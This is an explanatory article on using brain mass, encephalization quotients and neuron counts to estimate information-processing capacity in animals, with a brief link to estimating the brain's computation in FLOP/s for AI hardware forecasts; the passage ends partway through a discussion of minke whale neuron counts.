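# Brain size as a measure of information-processing capacity, and its use in estimating computation in brains and AI systems

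## What it means to read processing capacity off brain size

Brain size is the mass or volume of an animal's whole brain. Comparative neuroscientists, who study how nervous systems differ between species, have long used it to estimate how much information an animal can process. It is easy to measure, because researchers can weigh a fresh brain or get a volume from the cavity of a skull, even a fossil one. AI forecasters have used a version of this link between brain size and processing capacity to guess how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does.

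The best-known statement of the idea comes from Harry Jerison, a psychologist at the University of California who studied the brains and skull cavities of living and extinct mammals. In *Brain Size*, Jerison (1989) called the gross weight or volume of an adult mammal's brain a "natural biological statistic", meaning a measurable quantity that estimates something harder to measure. In his account, brain size estimates the structure and function typical of a species, including its total capacity for processing information. The claim is about differences between species, so it does not justify ranking individuals within a species by brain weight.

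### Terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own as spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the neuron releases small molecules that change the receiving cell's voltage. One neuron may have up to 10,000 synapses, according to *Nested information processing in the living world*, and memory depends on changes in their strength. Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion, using a cell-counting method her laboratory had developed.

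The cerebral cortex is the sheet of neurons that covers a mammal's forebrain, and in larger species it is folded. The cerebellum is a smaller, very finely folded structure at the back of the brain. By Herculano-Houzel's counts, it has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, even though the human cortex and the fibres beneath it make up about 82 percent of the brain. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain in any vertebrate, and in mammals it includes the cortex. Birds have a pallium but no cortex of the mammalian kind.

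A power law relates two quantities through an exponent, as in y = a × x^b. If b is 1, doubling x doubles y; if b is 2/3, doubling x multiplies y by only about 1.6. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The usual measure of computer speed is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### From weight to surface to neurons

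Jerison's case rested mainly on the finding that, across mammals, brain weight predicts the surface area of the entire cortex. If a large brain were simply a small brain enlarged, its surface area would grow only as the 2/3 power of its volume. Hofman (2014) calculated in *Evolution of the human brain* that a mouse brain of 0.5 cubic centimetres, enlarged to the human volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres, would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex. The human cortex actually measures about 2,000 square centimetres, because brains fold as they get larger. Among mammals with folded brains, surface area rises almost in proportion to volume, so one can estimate the area of the cortex from the brain's weight.

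Jerison's *Digitized Fossil Brains* (2012) uses cortical surface area to estimate the total number of neurons, or "information processing units". This assumes that the number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortex is constant. In 1980, Rockel and colleagues had reported such a constant, about 147,000, in various mammals. Multiplying this by the human cortex's area of 200,000 square millimetres gives about 29 billion cortical neurons.

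In later counts, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found instead that the number of neurons under a given area of cortex varies at least threefold between primate species. She also estimates that the cortex holds 20 to 25 percent of all brain neurons in most mammals, including humans. That is 17 to 22 billion neurons in a human, so the surface method's estimate is too high by a factor of roughly 1.5. That error is acceptable for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the threefold variation is a more serious problem for ranking primates.

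A further gap in the inference is that the claim is about *total* capacity, but the cortex holds a minority of the brain's neurons. Herculano-Houzel also found that the number of neurons in the cerebellum rises in step with the number in the cortex across rodents, primates and insectivores. This partly closes the gap, because a count of cortical neurons also tracks the larger number in the cerebellum, at least in the mammals her laboratory has examined.

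### Proper mass and mass action

The reasoning behind the statistic goes back to what Jerison (1973) called the principle of proper mass. Wylie, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and Iwaniuk (2015) state the principle in *Integrating brain, behavior, and phylogeny to understand the evolution of sensory systems*: the size of a neural structure reflects its processing capacity. Anatomists can test the principle's predictions about single structures, and studies of birds have provided some good tests.

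To hover, hummingbirds must hold still in the air despite gusts and the jolts of their own wingbeats. One of the reflexes that steady them turns the eyes, head and body to follow any drift of the visual scene. Two small clusters of neurons drive this reflex, and Iwaniuk and Wylie predicted that both would be enlarged in hummingbirds. As a share of brain volume, one of them (the nucleus lentiformis mesencephali) was more than three times as large as in other birds. The other was not significantly larger, even though Iwaniuk and Wylie had chosen this case because the function of the tissue was so clear.

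The Wulst, a part of the pallium that handles vision in birds, gives a similarly mixed result. It is very large in owls, whose two eyes share a wide field of view, and across 58 species its relative size correlated with how far forward the eye sockets face. But hawks, eagles and falcons also perceive depth with two eyes, and their Wulst is relatively small. The oilbird, which roosts deep in caves, has an enlarged Wulst in which single-cell recordings found no binocular neurons. The enlargement may be left over from an ancestor that used both eyes to perceive depth, or it may serve touch, since the front of the Wulst also receives signals from the body surface. Wylie and colleagues advise caution because many structures do more than one job. Among mammals, raccoons and coatis forage differently, and electrical recordings show a corresponding difference in their brains, but *Digitized endocasts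 and brains* notes that their cortical folds do not differ.

This evidence gives reasonable support to a rule about brain parts with a known function, but much weaker support to a rule about whole brains. Wylie and colleagues cite an objection by Healy and Rowe, who hold that a brain consists of many distinct functional units, so we can learn little about behaviour from a change in its overall size.

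Jerison took the whole-brain version from the American psychologist Karl Lashley. In experiments published in 1929, Lashley damaged the cortex of rats, varying the size and location of the lesion, and tested the animals in mazes of differing difficulty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, performance depended critically on the size of the lesion, especially in difficult mazes, and not on its location. Lashley called the effect of size "mass action" and the unimportance of location "equipotentiality". Jerison extended mass action from damage within a species to differences between species.

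Lashley's data are weaker than their fame suggests. In *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, Thomas (1970) reanalysed the data on how well rats retained a maze they had already learned, grouping the animals by both the size and the location of the lesion. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, caused deficits that were relatively independent of total lesion size, which counts against both of Lashley's principles. Thomas judged that Lashley had too few rats in each group to settle the matter for the learning of new mazes.

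Even with perfect data, it would be hard to infer differences between species from the effects of lesions. A rat that loses a tenth of its cortex also loses connections that the rest of its brain relied on, so its impairment doesn't show that a species with a tenth more cortex gains a corresponding amount of any ability. The two lines of support also conflict, because Lashley held that location in the brain hardly matters, while the hummingbird result depends on location mattering a great deal.

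### Three meanings of "capacity"

Part of the difficulty is that "capacity" has several meanings. Sometimes it means the number of processing units, usually neurons and occasionally synapses, which an anatomist can count in dead tissue. Sometimes it means operations per second, which also depends on how often the units signal and how many operations each signal involves. Sometimes it means measured cognitive performance, or how well an animal does on a task. Performance depends on how the brain is organised as well as on how much it can process, and on the animal's senses and its interest in the reward.

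Arguments can easily shift from one meaning of processing capacity to another. Herculano-Houzel criticizes the familiar argument that, because brains consist of neurons, a larger brain should have more of them, and that, because neurons are the brain's computational units, an animal with a larger brain should have greater computational abilities and be cleverer. This argument infers neuron count from mass, computing rate from neuron count, and performance from computing rate, without new evidence at any step. It would rank elephants, whose brains are two to three times the mass of ours, above humans, and cows level with chimpanzees, since both have brains of about 400 grams.

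She argues that the inference fails at its first step, from brain size to neuron count, because brains of equal mass in different orders of mammals can hold very different numbers of neurons. That may well explain the example of the cow, but it doesn't resolve the later steps, since even a correct neuron count doesn't measure how fast a brain processes information or how well an animal performs on tests.

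Jerison was more careful about performance than many who have cited him. Jerison (1985), in *Animal Intelligence as Encephalization*, tied unusual behaviours to processing capacity beyond what differences in body size account for, which his encephalization quotient is meant to measure. He held that different species had used this surplus differently, and he wrote of "intelligences" in the plural. If he was right, capacity estimates can't be checked on one scale of performance for every species, only against particular abilities in particular animals. The search for such a scale within our own species has a poor history. The textbook box *Brain Size and Intelligence* notes that relating overall brain size to a broad index such as an intelligence test "has caused considerable trouble".

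### The inference as a product

An estimator who wants a rate has to supply everything that the word "capacity" leaves out. Written in full, the inference is a multiplication:

operations per second = brain mass × neurons per gram × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Multiplying brain mass by neurons per gram and synapses per neuron gives the number of synapses. Multiplying that number by the signalling rate gives signals per second, and multiplying again by the operations per signal gives computer operations per second. The formula does not use any measurement of performance.

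A 1,500-gram human brain with 86 billion neurons has about 57 million neurons per gram. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses, the top of the range, and each synapse handles one signal per second at one operation per signal, the estimate is 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The signalling rate and the number of operations per signal are placeholders, and neither can be inferred from the brain's weight. If the true signalling rate were ten times lower, the estimate would be ten times lower, and if each signal took a hundred operations to imitate, it would be a hundred times higher.

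Mass alone can stand in for the whole product only if the other four factors are the same in every brain compared, or change with mass in a known way. Suppose that neurons per gram were inversely proportional to the cube root of brain mass. A brain eight times heavier would then have half as many neurons in each gram, and four times as many in all. Someone who assumed a constant density would be wrong by a factor of two, but could correct the estimate if they knew the rule. Jerison listed several features that change with brain size, including average neuron density, cortical thickness, the spread of the neurons' branches, and the ratio of neurons to glia, the brain's supporting cells. Mass can still stand in for the product despite such changes, provided that they follow the same known rule in all the species compared.

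Differences in neuron density and in synapses per neuron can also offset each other. Herculano-Houzel reports that a few studies suggest the number of synapses in a given volume of brain is about the same across species. If so, a brain with fewer neurons per gram has more synapses per neuron, and mass tracks the number of synapses even where it is a poor guide to the number of neurons. This would help anyone estimating FLOP/s from brain mass, since signals pass at synapses. But it would also mean that the cow and the chimpanzee, whose brains have similar mass, have similar numbers of synapses. In that case, either the number of synapses doesn't explain the difference between them, or synapse density does vary across species. Herculano-Houzel points out that nobody had examined synapse density systematically.

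Brains also differ in the mix of tissue that makes up their mass. White matter, the bundles of long fibres that carry signals between regions, makes up 9 percent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 percent in humans, by Hofman's figures. Heavier primate brains therefore have a larger share of their mass in tissue that contains very few synapses. Hofman argues that, because of constraints like this, a brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, and further growth would make it less efficient. If he is right, mass is no longer a guide to capacity in brains above that size.

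The estimate is a product of several factors, so their errors multiply. If the four factors other than mass are each wrong threefold in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 81.

Forecasters accept this because a figure for the brain in FLOP/s would let them estimate when machines will match it. Engineers know how many FLOP/s a computer delivers and what it costs, and they can chart how both have changed over the years. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such a forecast using a figure for the brain that he scaled up from the retina. The resulting date applies only to hardware, since a machine with as many FLOP/s as a brain still needs software that puts them to use.

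## Choosing between total, relative and regional brain size

For the first factor in that product, the estimator must choose between whole-brain mass, brain mass corrected for body size, and the mass of a single region such as the cortex. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, mammal brains range from less than 0.1 g in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to about 9 kg in the sperm whale. Correcting for body mass removes most of this variation, which spans roughly five orders of magnitude.

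Even when using uncorrected brain sizes, it is safer not to mix brains and endocasts (casts of the skull cavity) in one comparison. *Digitized endocasts and brains* includes a raccoon brain of 26 ml and an endocast of 54 ml from another raccoon. An endocast is usually somewhat larger than the brain because the cavity also holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid, but a twofold gap probably has other causes too, such as shrinkage of the preserved brain.

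### The encephalization quotient

Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's actual brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body mass. With both masses in grams, and with the constants that van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, take from Jerison, the formula is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

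A human with a 1,370 g brain and a 70 kg body has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 6.7. The body mass in grams, 70,000, raised to the two-thirds power is about 1,700, so the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 1,700, or 204 g, and the EQ is 1,370 ÷ 204. A gorilla with a 500 g brain and a 120 kg body has an expected brain mass of 292 g and an EQ of 1.7. A capuchin, a small monkey of Central and South America, has a brain of about 70 g and a body of about 3 kg. Its expected brain mass is 25 g, and its EQ is 2.8.

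Jerison expected an exponent of 2/3 because he thought of the brain as making a two-dimensional map of a three-dimensional body. On this view, brain size should follow the body's surface area, which grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) describes the main rival, an exponent of 3/4, which other researchers derived from the energy that brain tissue uses.

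Changing the exponent means changing the constant too. For both lines to predict a 12 g brain for a 1 kg animal, the constant for the 3/4 line must be 0.0675. The table compares the two lines. The masses for the human, zebra and cat come from Jerison's data, and those for the gorilla and capuchin are round figures.

| Animal | Brain (g) | Body (kg) | EQ with exponent 2/3 | EQ with exponent 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
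| Human | 1,370 | 70 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Capuchin | 70 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Gorilla | 500 | 120 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Zebra | 625 | 300 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Cat | 25 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The constant rescales every score by the same factor, so only the exponent can change the ranking. Here the zebra and the cat swap places. The human stays on top with any plausible exponent, and the capuchin stays above the gorilla with any exponent greater than about 0.53. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, similarly found that different scaling methods produced different results in primate data.

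Relative brain size also depends on the reference group. *In the Light of Evolution* gives figures showing that the human brain is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of our size, but only about three times as heavy as expected for a primate of our size.

EQ is also unstable. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* points out that an individual's EQ changes over its life as its body mass does. If the 70 kg human above gained 30 kg, their EQ would fall from 6.7 to 5.3 with no change in the brain. Body mass also affects comparisons between breeds. In Jerison's data, a 400 kg Arabian horse has an EQ of 1.03 and an 800 kg draft horse has an EQ of 0.85, although the draft horse's brain is about a third larger.

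### The case for a correction

A large body has more muscle to control and more skin sending signals to the brain. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, discusses this "somatic factor", a term of Jerison's, and notes as support that larger mammals also have larger spinal cords. On this view, part of a large animal's brain is used to run the body, and only the rest is available for flexible behaviour. Some bodily functions probably need little or no extra brain tissue in a bigger animal; the circuit that controls breathing, for example, does much the same job in a mouse and an elephant. That would help explain why brain size increases more slowly than body size across species.

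If surplus brain mass is what matters, it makes more sense to subtract the expected mass from the actual mass than to divide by it. Jerison (1973) called the neurons beyond what the body requires "extra neurons" and considered them a better indicator of intelligence than EQ. In a rough calculation using the expected masses above, the surplus is 1,370 − 204 = 1,166 g for the human, 208 g for the gorilla and 45 g for the capuchin. At the human average of about 57 million neurons per gram, these are about 66 billion, 12 billion and 2.6 billion extra neurons. Using one density for all three species is a simplification, but it is good enough to show that the order changes, since the gorilla has a lower EQ than the capuchin but more than four times its surplus.

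The expected mass comes from a line through the actual brains of mammals, which already include whatever tissue those animals use for cognition. The line therefore shows how much brain a typical mammal has, which may be far more than its body needs. This is a problem for both this calculation and the usual reading of EQ. A llama in Jerison's data has a 172 g brain and a 150 kg body, for which the formula predicts 339 g. If the formula gave the mass a body needs, the llama would lack about half the brain tissue required to run its body. Van Schaik and colleagues argue more generally that the line across species greatly overestimates the tissue required for purely bodily functions.

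### What goes wrong with a ratio

Capuchins have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas outperform them in the comparative work that Herculano-Houzel cites. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, describe this mismatch between EQ and ability as a double dissociation. It involves only one pair of species, but van Schaik and colleagues also found that brain size, unlike EQ, predicted memory scores across 41 primate species.

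A likely reason is that evolution can change EQ through either brain size or body size. The gorilla's EQ is low largely because its body is big. With the same brain in a 30 kg body, its EQ would be 4.3. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021) found that shifts in the slope relating brain to body often involve marked changes in body size, and that the largest-brained mammals reached their large relative brain sizes by very different paths. Two species may therefore have the same EQ because one evolved a larger brain and the other a smaller body.

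Researchers disagree about whether brain size lags behind body size as body size evolves. *Why big brains?* cites evidence of a lag in carnivores but none in primates. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reanalysed the earlier primate data with more sophisticated statistics and concluded that body size does seem to change first. Venditti and colleagues attribute apparent lags to fitting a straight line to the curved relationship between brain and body size. If the lags are real, a lineage that has recently become larger will have a low EQ for a while, regardless of what its brain can do.

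A more basic objection to using EQ to estimate computation is that it has no units. Brain mass can be converted into a number of neurons, and then into operations, but the human EQ of 6.7 can't be converted into either. A mouse with a 0.5 g brain and a 20 g body would have an EQ of about 0.57, one-twelfth of the human figure, but its brain would have only about 1/2,700 of the mass of a human brain. Scaling a human compute estimate down by EQ instead of by mass would therefore give an answer about 230 times higher for the mouse.

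### Proposals to replace or repair EQ

In 2021, van Schaik and colleagues proposed a different way to estimate how much of the brain serves the body. The researchers assumed that males and females of a species, which have the same body plan, also have equivalent cognitive abilities. Where males are much bigger than females, the difference in brain mass between the sexes should therefore show how much extra brain a bigger body needs.

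Earlier researchers had tried fitting lines within species but gave up because estimation error made the slopes too low by an unknown amount. The 2021 study limited this error by using only primates with large samples and large differences between the sexes, and by fitting the line through the average male and the average female. The resulting exponent was about 0.27, which means that expected brain size rises by about 21 percent when body size doubles, compared with 59 percent on Jerison's line. The gorilla then scores well above the capuchin, because 0.27 is below 0.53, the exponent at which their ranking reverses.

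van Schaik and colleagues give the body's share as 0.065 × body mass^0.27 and treat the remainder as the "cognitive brain". With masses in grams, the body's share is only 1.3 g for a 70 kg human and 1.5 g for a 120 kg gorilla. Subtracting so little changes almost nothing, and across the primates in their study the corrected figure correlates above 0.98 with total brain mass. In practice, then, this replacement for EQ is very close to using total brain size.

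However, the "cognitive brain" that remains after the subtraction includes tissue for sensation and movement, so the name is not fully accurate. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, warn that because these functions are also closely tied to brain size, the correlation between brain size and cognition may be spurious.

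Venditti and colleagues question the straight line itself. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and EQ measures how far a species lies above or below that line. With data on 1,504 mammal species, they found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic axes. Their model adds a squared term:

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass) + c × [log(body mass)]²

They estimated c at about −0.019, so the exponent falls by about 0.04 with each tenfold increase in body mass. Brain size changes about 44 percent less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals. They found a similar curve in 1,182 species of birds.

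A straight line fitted to curved data overestimates the expected brain size of the largest animals, so their EQs come out too low. Large mammals therefore rank low on EQ partly because of the fit. The cause of the curve is unknown. Venditti and colleagues accounted for metabolic rate in 572 species and a measure of brain connectivity in 104, but neither removed the curve.

Willemet considers two flaws fatal to EQ. The first is that the exponent differs between groups of mammals, so no single value holds for all of them. If Venditti and colleagues are right, one curve accounts for those differences, and a repaired EQ could divide actual brain mass by the mass the curve predicts. That would not fix the second flaw, which is that brains are organized differently in different groups. Willemet found that monkeys and apes have on average about twice as much neocortex (the main, layered part of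 the cortex) as carnivores with a similar-sized medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Equal EQs in the two groups can therefore describe brains with different compositions.

### Measuring one region

Measuring a single region lets an estimator include only the tissue that performs the function of interest. This suits a structure with one well-understood function, but estimators usually choose the cortex, which has many functions and whose mass is a misleading measure of its processing capacity.

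The human cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but holds only about a fifth of its neurons. The cerebellum makes up about 10 percent of the brain's volume and, according to Magielse and colleagues, holds about 80 percent of its neurons. In a 1,400 g brain, that works out to about 15 million neurons per gram of cortex and 490 million per gram of cerebellum.

Using mass to convert between regional and whole-brain neuron counts produces large errors. Scaling up from 17 billion cortical neurons by mass gives 21 billion for the whole brain, a quarter of the true number. Multiplying the mass of the cortex by the average neuron density of the whole brain gives about 70 billion cortical neurons, four times too many. Neuron counts, in turn, may overstate the cerebellum's share of the brain's computation, since most of its neurons are granule cells, which have only about four short branches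 for receiving signals.

The boundary of the region is another source of error. The studies that Herculano-Houzel cites put the human cortex at 75.5 to 84 percent of the brain. This range matters for the neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex divided by the size of the rest of the brain. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* ranks this ratio with absolute brain size among the best predictors of primate cognition. Those percentages give a human ratio between 3.1 and 5.3. The cortex's share of the brain hardly distinguishes species. It is 73.0 percent in the chimpanzee and 74.5 percent in the horse.

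Regional data are also scarce. Van Schaik and colleagues had whole-brain masses for 40 of their 41 primate species, but they had measurements of the prefrontal and primary visual cortex for too few species to run formal tests. Their results for the whole neocortex were virtually identical to those for the whole brain. That is unsurprising when the neocortex makes up most of the brain's mass, and it means that measuring the neocortex separately may add very little.

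### Which measure to use

An estimate of operations per second should use an absolute quantity, either for the whole brain, if the question is about everything a brain does, or for one region, if the question is about that region's work and someone has counted its neurons. The share of the brain that controls the body can stay in the estimate, because controlling a body is also information processing. Even on Jerison's line, that share is only 15 percent of the human brain, so subtracting it would barely change an order-of-magnitude estimate.

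Relative measures suit questions about selection and body size, such as whether a lineage evolved bigger brains than its growth in body size would explain. Venditti and colleagues took this approach, reconstructing how brain and body mass changed along each branch of the mammal family tree after allowing for the curved relationship between the two. Among primates, brain mass increased on more than 80 percent of the branches and body mass on fewer than 65 percent, so shrinking bodies cannot be the main reason why primates have large brains for their size. Total brain mass alone could not have shown this, because it also tends to rise when a lineage evolves bigger bodies.

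## Converting brain mass into a number of neurons

The second factor in the product is neuron packing density, the number of neurons in a gram or cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Density varies between species. In whole-brain counts, a minke whale has about 21 million neurons per gram, a human has 57 million, and a mouse has roughly 150 million. The simplest method, using the human density for every brain, would therefore overestimate the whale's neuron count by a factor of more than two and a half and underestimate the mouse's by about the same factor.

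### The assumption of uniform packing

The case for uniformity came from the cortex, where Rockel and colleagues reported a constant 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface. They counted the neurons in columns of tissue 30 by 25 micrometres across, running through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 neurons per column in several cortical areas and in species from mouse to human. The one exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had far more.

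If the number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface is constant, their density is inversely proportional to the thickness of the cortex. At 147,000 neurons per square millimetre of surface, a cortex 1 mm thick has 147,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and one 3 mm thick has 49,000. Larger brains tend to have a thicker cortex, so Rockel's constant allows density to fall as brains grow, but only as fast as the cortex thickens.

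Measured neuron densities fall faster than that. In 1954, Donald Tower reported that neurons become sparser in larger brains. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) cites his figure of about 7,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies, in whales and elephants. At that density, fitting 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface would need a cortex 21 mm thick, which is thicker than any mammal's. Brian Cragg found in 1967 that monkey cortex also has fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than mouse cortex.

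*Of mice and men* (2025) reports about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the mouse's temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, and 25,700 in the human's. The human cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick, so at that density it would have between 51,000 and 103,000 neurons under each square millimetre of surface.

Some researchers still defend uniformity. In 2013, Carlo and Stevens repeated Rockel's counts with modern sampling methods and upheld the constant, although Herculano-Houzel's laboratory had found threefold variation among primates. The disagreement may come partly from where researchers sample, because neuron density varies a good deal within a single cortex. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, found 18.8 million neurons per gram of grey matter in the human frontal lobe and 30.8 million in the occipital lobe, at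 the back of the brain. Samples from a few matching sites could therefore agree across species even if the averages for the whole cortex differ.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Anatomists used to count neurons mainly by stereology. They counted the cells in small sampling boxes within thin slices of tissue, then multiplied up to the volume of the whole structure. This needs many samples where density varies from place to place, and shrinkage of the tissue during preparation can distort the result. The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids both problems by dissolving the tissue before anyone counts it. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, followed these steps:

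1. Harden the brain in a fixative, divide it into regions such as the cortex and cerebellum, cut these into blocks, and weigh each block.
2. Grind each block in a detergent solution, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, record the volume of the liquid, and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
4. Count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope, and multiply the average number per millilitre by the total volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells in the block.
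5. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, and examine at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction carry it.
6. Multiply the number of cells by that fraction to get the number of neurons, and add up the blocks.

Suppose a block produces 50 millilitres of liquid, and samples of 100 nanolitres contain 100 nuclei on average. The liquid then contains one million nuclei per millilitre, or 50 million in total. If 200 of the 500 nuclei examined carry NeuN, the block has 20 million neurons. Chance gives an error of about 5 percent in the average of the four samples and a similar error in the fraction of nuclei that carry NeuN, or 7 to 8 percent combined. The percentage error for a whole structure is smaller, because random errors in many blocks tend to cancel out.

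Errors that affect every block in the same way do not cancel. A few types of neuron lack NeuN, including the Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats such cells as too few to affect the totals, which is reasonable given how many other neurons these structures contain. Weak staining in poorly preserved tissue would be more serious, because the method would then count neurons as other kinds of cell.

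Independent laboratories have obtained similar counts with the fractionator and with careful stereology. According to Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, fractionator counts for human brains vary by about 25 percent, while stereological counts of some structures vary by 100 to 300 percent. The fractionator's main drawback is that it destroys the tissue's architecture, so it does not show the size of individual neurons, their branches or their connections.

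### Neuronal scaling rules

With counts from many species, Herculano-Houzel's laboratory could fit a neuronal scaling rule to each group of mammals. This is a power law relating brain mass to the number of neurons:

brain mass = a × (number of neurons)^b

The exponent b differs between groups and between parts of the brain. Herculano-Houzel gives these values:

| Group | Whole brain | Cortex | Cerebellum |
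|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.37 |
| Insectivores | 1.02 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Primates | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.99 |

With ten times as many neurons, a rodent brain is 10^1.55, or about 35, times as heavy, but a primate brain is only about 11 times as heavy. For each tenfold increase in brain mass, neuron density therefore falls by a factor of about 2.3 in rodents but only about 1.1 in primates. The rodent rule is close to the earlier illustration in which density was inversely proportional to the cube root of brain mass.

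Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that neurons get larger as rodent brains gain neurons, while in primates their average size hardly changes. A neuron's size here includes all its branches and its axon. Non-neuronal cells, mostly glia and blood vessel cells, have about the same density in all the mammals her laboratory has examined, so a lower neuron density implies larger neurons.

Another method gives some support to this account. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) counted cells directly under the microscope and found 0.6 non-neuronal cells per neuron in mouse cortex and 2.3 in human cortex. Multiplied by the neuron densities in *Of mice and men*, these ratios give about 83,000 non-neuronal cells per cubic millimetre in the mouse and 59,000 in the human. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different areas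 of mouse cortex. Still, non-neuronal cell density differs between the species by a factor of only 1.4, while neuron density differs more than fivefold.

The best-known use of the rodent rule is estimating how much a rodent brain would weigh if it had 86 billion neurons, the human number. Herculano-Houzel's estimate is 35 kg. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, provides a check. Its 75 g brain has 1.6 billion neurons, and the human number is 54 times larger, so the predicted mass is 54^1.55, or about 480, times 75 g, which is 36 kg.

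Rounding the exponent to 1.5 lowers the answer to 30 kg, and raising it to 1.6 gives 44 kg. The exponent matters more when the calculation starts from a mouse. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, so the calculation has to scale the neuron count up about 1,200 times, and going from 1.5 to 1.6 doubles the answer.

The choice of group matters more. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted a power law to non-primate mammals with an exponent of 1.29, which gives a brain mass of about 6 kg for 86 billion neurons. Their power law for primates has an exponent of 1.13 and gives 1.6 kg, close to the mass of a human brain. The 35 kg figure comes from extrapolating the rodent trend to more than 450 times the mass of a capybara's brain, so it is a poor guide to the mass of a large non-primate brain.

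### Animals that break a single conversion

The scaling rules show why the cow and the chimpanzee are so different even though both have brains of about 400 g. For a brain of that mass, the scaling lines in Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict about 7 billion neurons in an artiodactyl (an even-toed hoofed mammal, such as a cow) and 25 billion in a primate. The difference is proportionally larger in the cortex, with about 0.9 billion neurons in the artiodactyl and 7 billion in the primate. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* found "a highly folded cortex with few neurons". A folded cortex with a large surface therefore need not have many neurons, which is a further problem for Jerison's method of estimating neurons from surface area.

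Direct counts show a similar contrast between a monkey and a rodent. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52 g brain, more than twice as many as a capybara has in 75 g. The capuchin's cortex has about four times as many neurons as the capybara's.

Neither the rodent rule nor the primate rule accurately predicts both the total number of neurons in an African elephant's brain and the number in its cortex. Before anyone had counted them, Herculano-Houzel calculated that the brain would have 23 billion neurons under the rodent rule and 241 billion under the primate rule. The later count, from a single animal, was 257 billion, close to the primate prediction. But the cortex had only about 5.6 billion, much closer to the 3 billion predicted by the rodent rule than to the 62 billion predicted by the primate rule. The elephant has about 45 neurons in its cerebellum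 for every one in its cortex, instead of the usual four. Assuming that the cortex held the usual fifth of the total would therefore give about 51 billion cortical neurons, nine times too many.

Individual carnivore species can also fall far from the trend that a scaling rule describes for their group. The brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex, perhaps because of energy shortages linked to hibernation, while the raccoon has twice the expected number of neurons in every major part of its brain. Among the eight carnivore species in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, the species with the most cortical neurons did not have the largest brain.

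Parrots and songbirds have many more neurons per gram of brain than most mammals with brains of similar size. A raven has about 2.2 billion neurons in a brain of roughly 14 g, and a blue-and-yellow macaw has about 3.1 billion in roughly 21 g. Both have around 150 million neurons per gram, more than two and a half times the human density. The goldcrest, one of Europe's smallest songbirds, has a slightly smaller brain than a mouse but more than twice as many neurons, about 164 million. That is about 450 million per gram, so neuron density falls as brain size increases among songbirds as well.

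Reptiles have far fewer neurons than birds. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022) used the fractionator on both groups and found about 80 million neurons in a Nile crocodile, not many more than in a mouse. Anyone estimating the number of neurons in a dinosaur therefore has to decide whether its brain was more like a bird's or a reptile's.

### The minke whale count

Whales have the largest brains of any animal, and the two counting methods give estimates for the whale cortex that differ by a factor of four. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, not far below the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues applied the fractionator to one adult male minke whale with a 2,684 g brain and found 3.2 billion. They processed the right half of the brain, including 148 blocks of cortex, and doubled the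 result.

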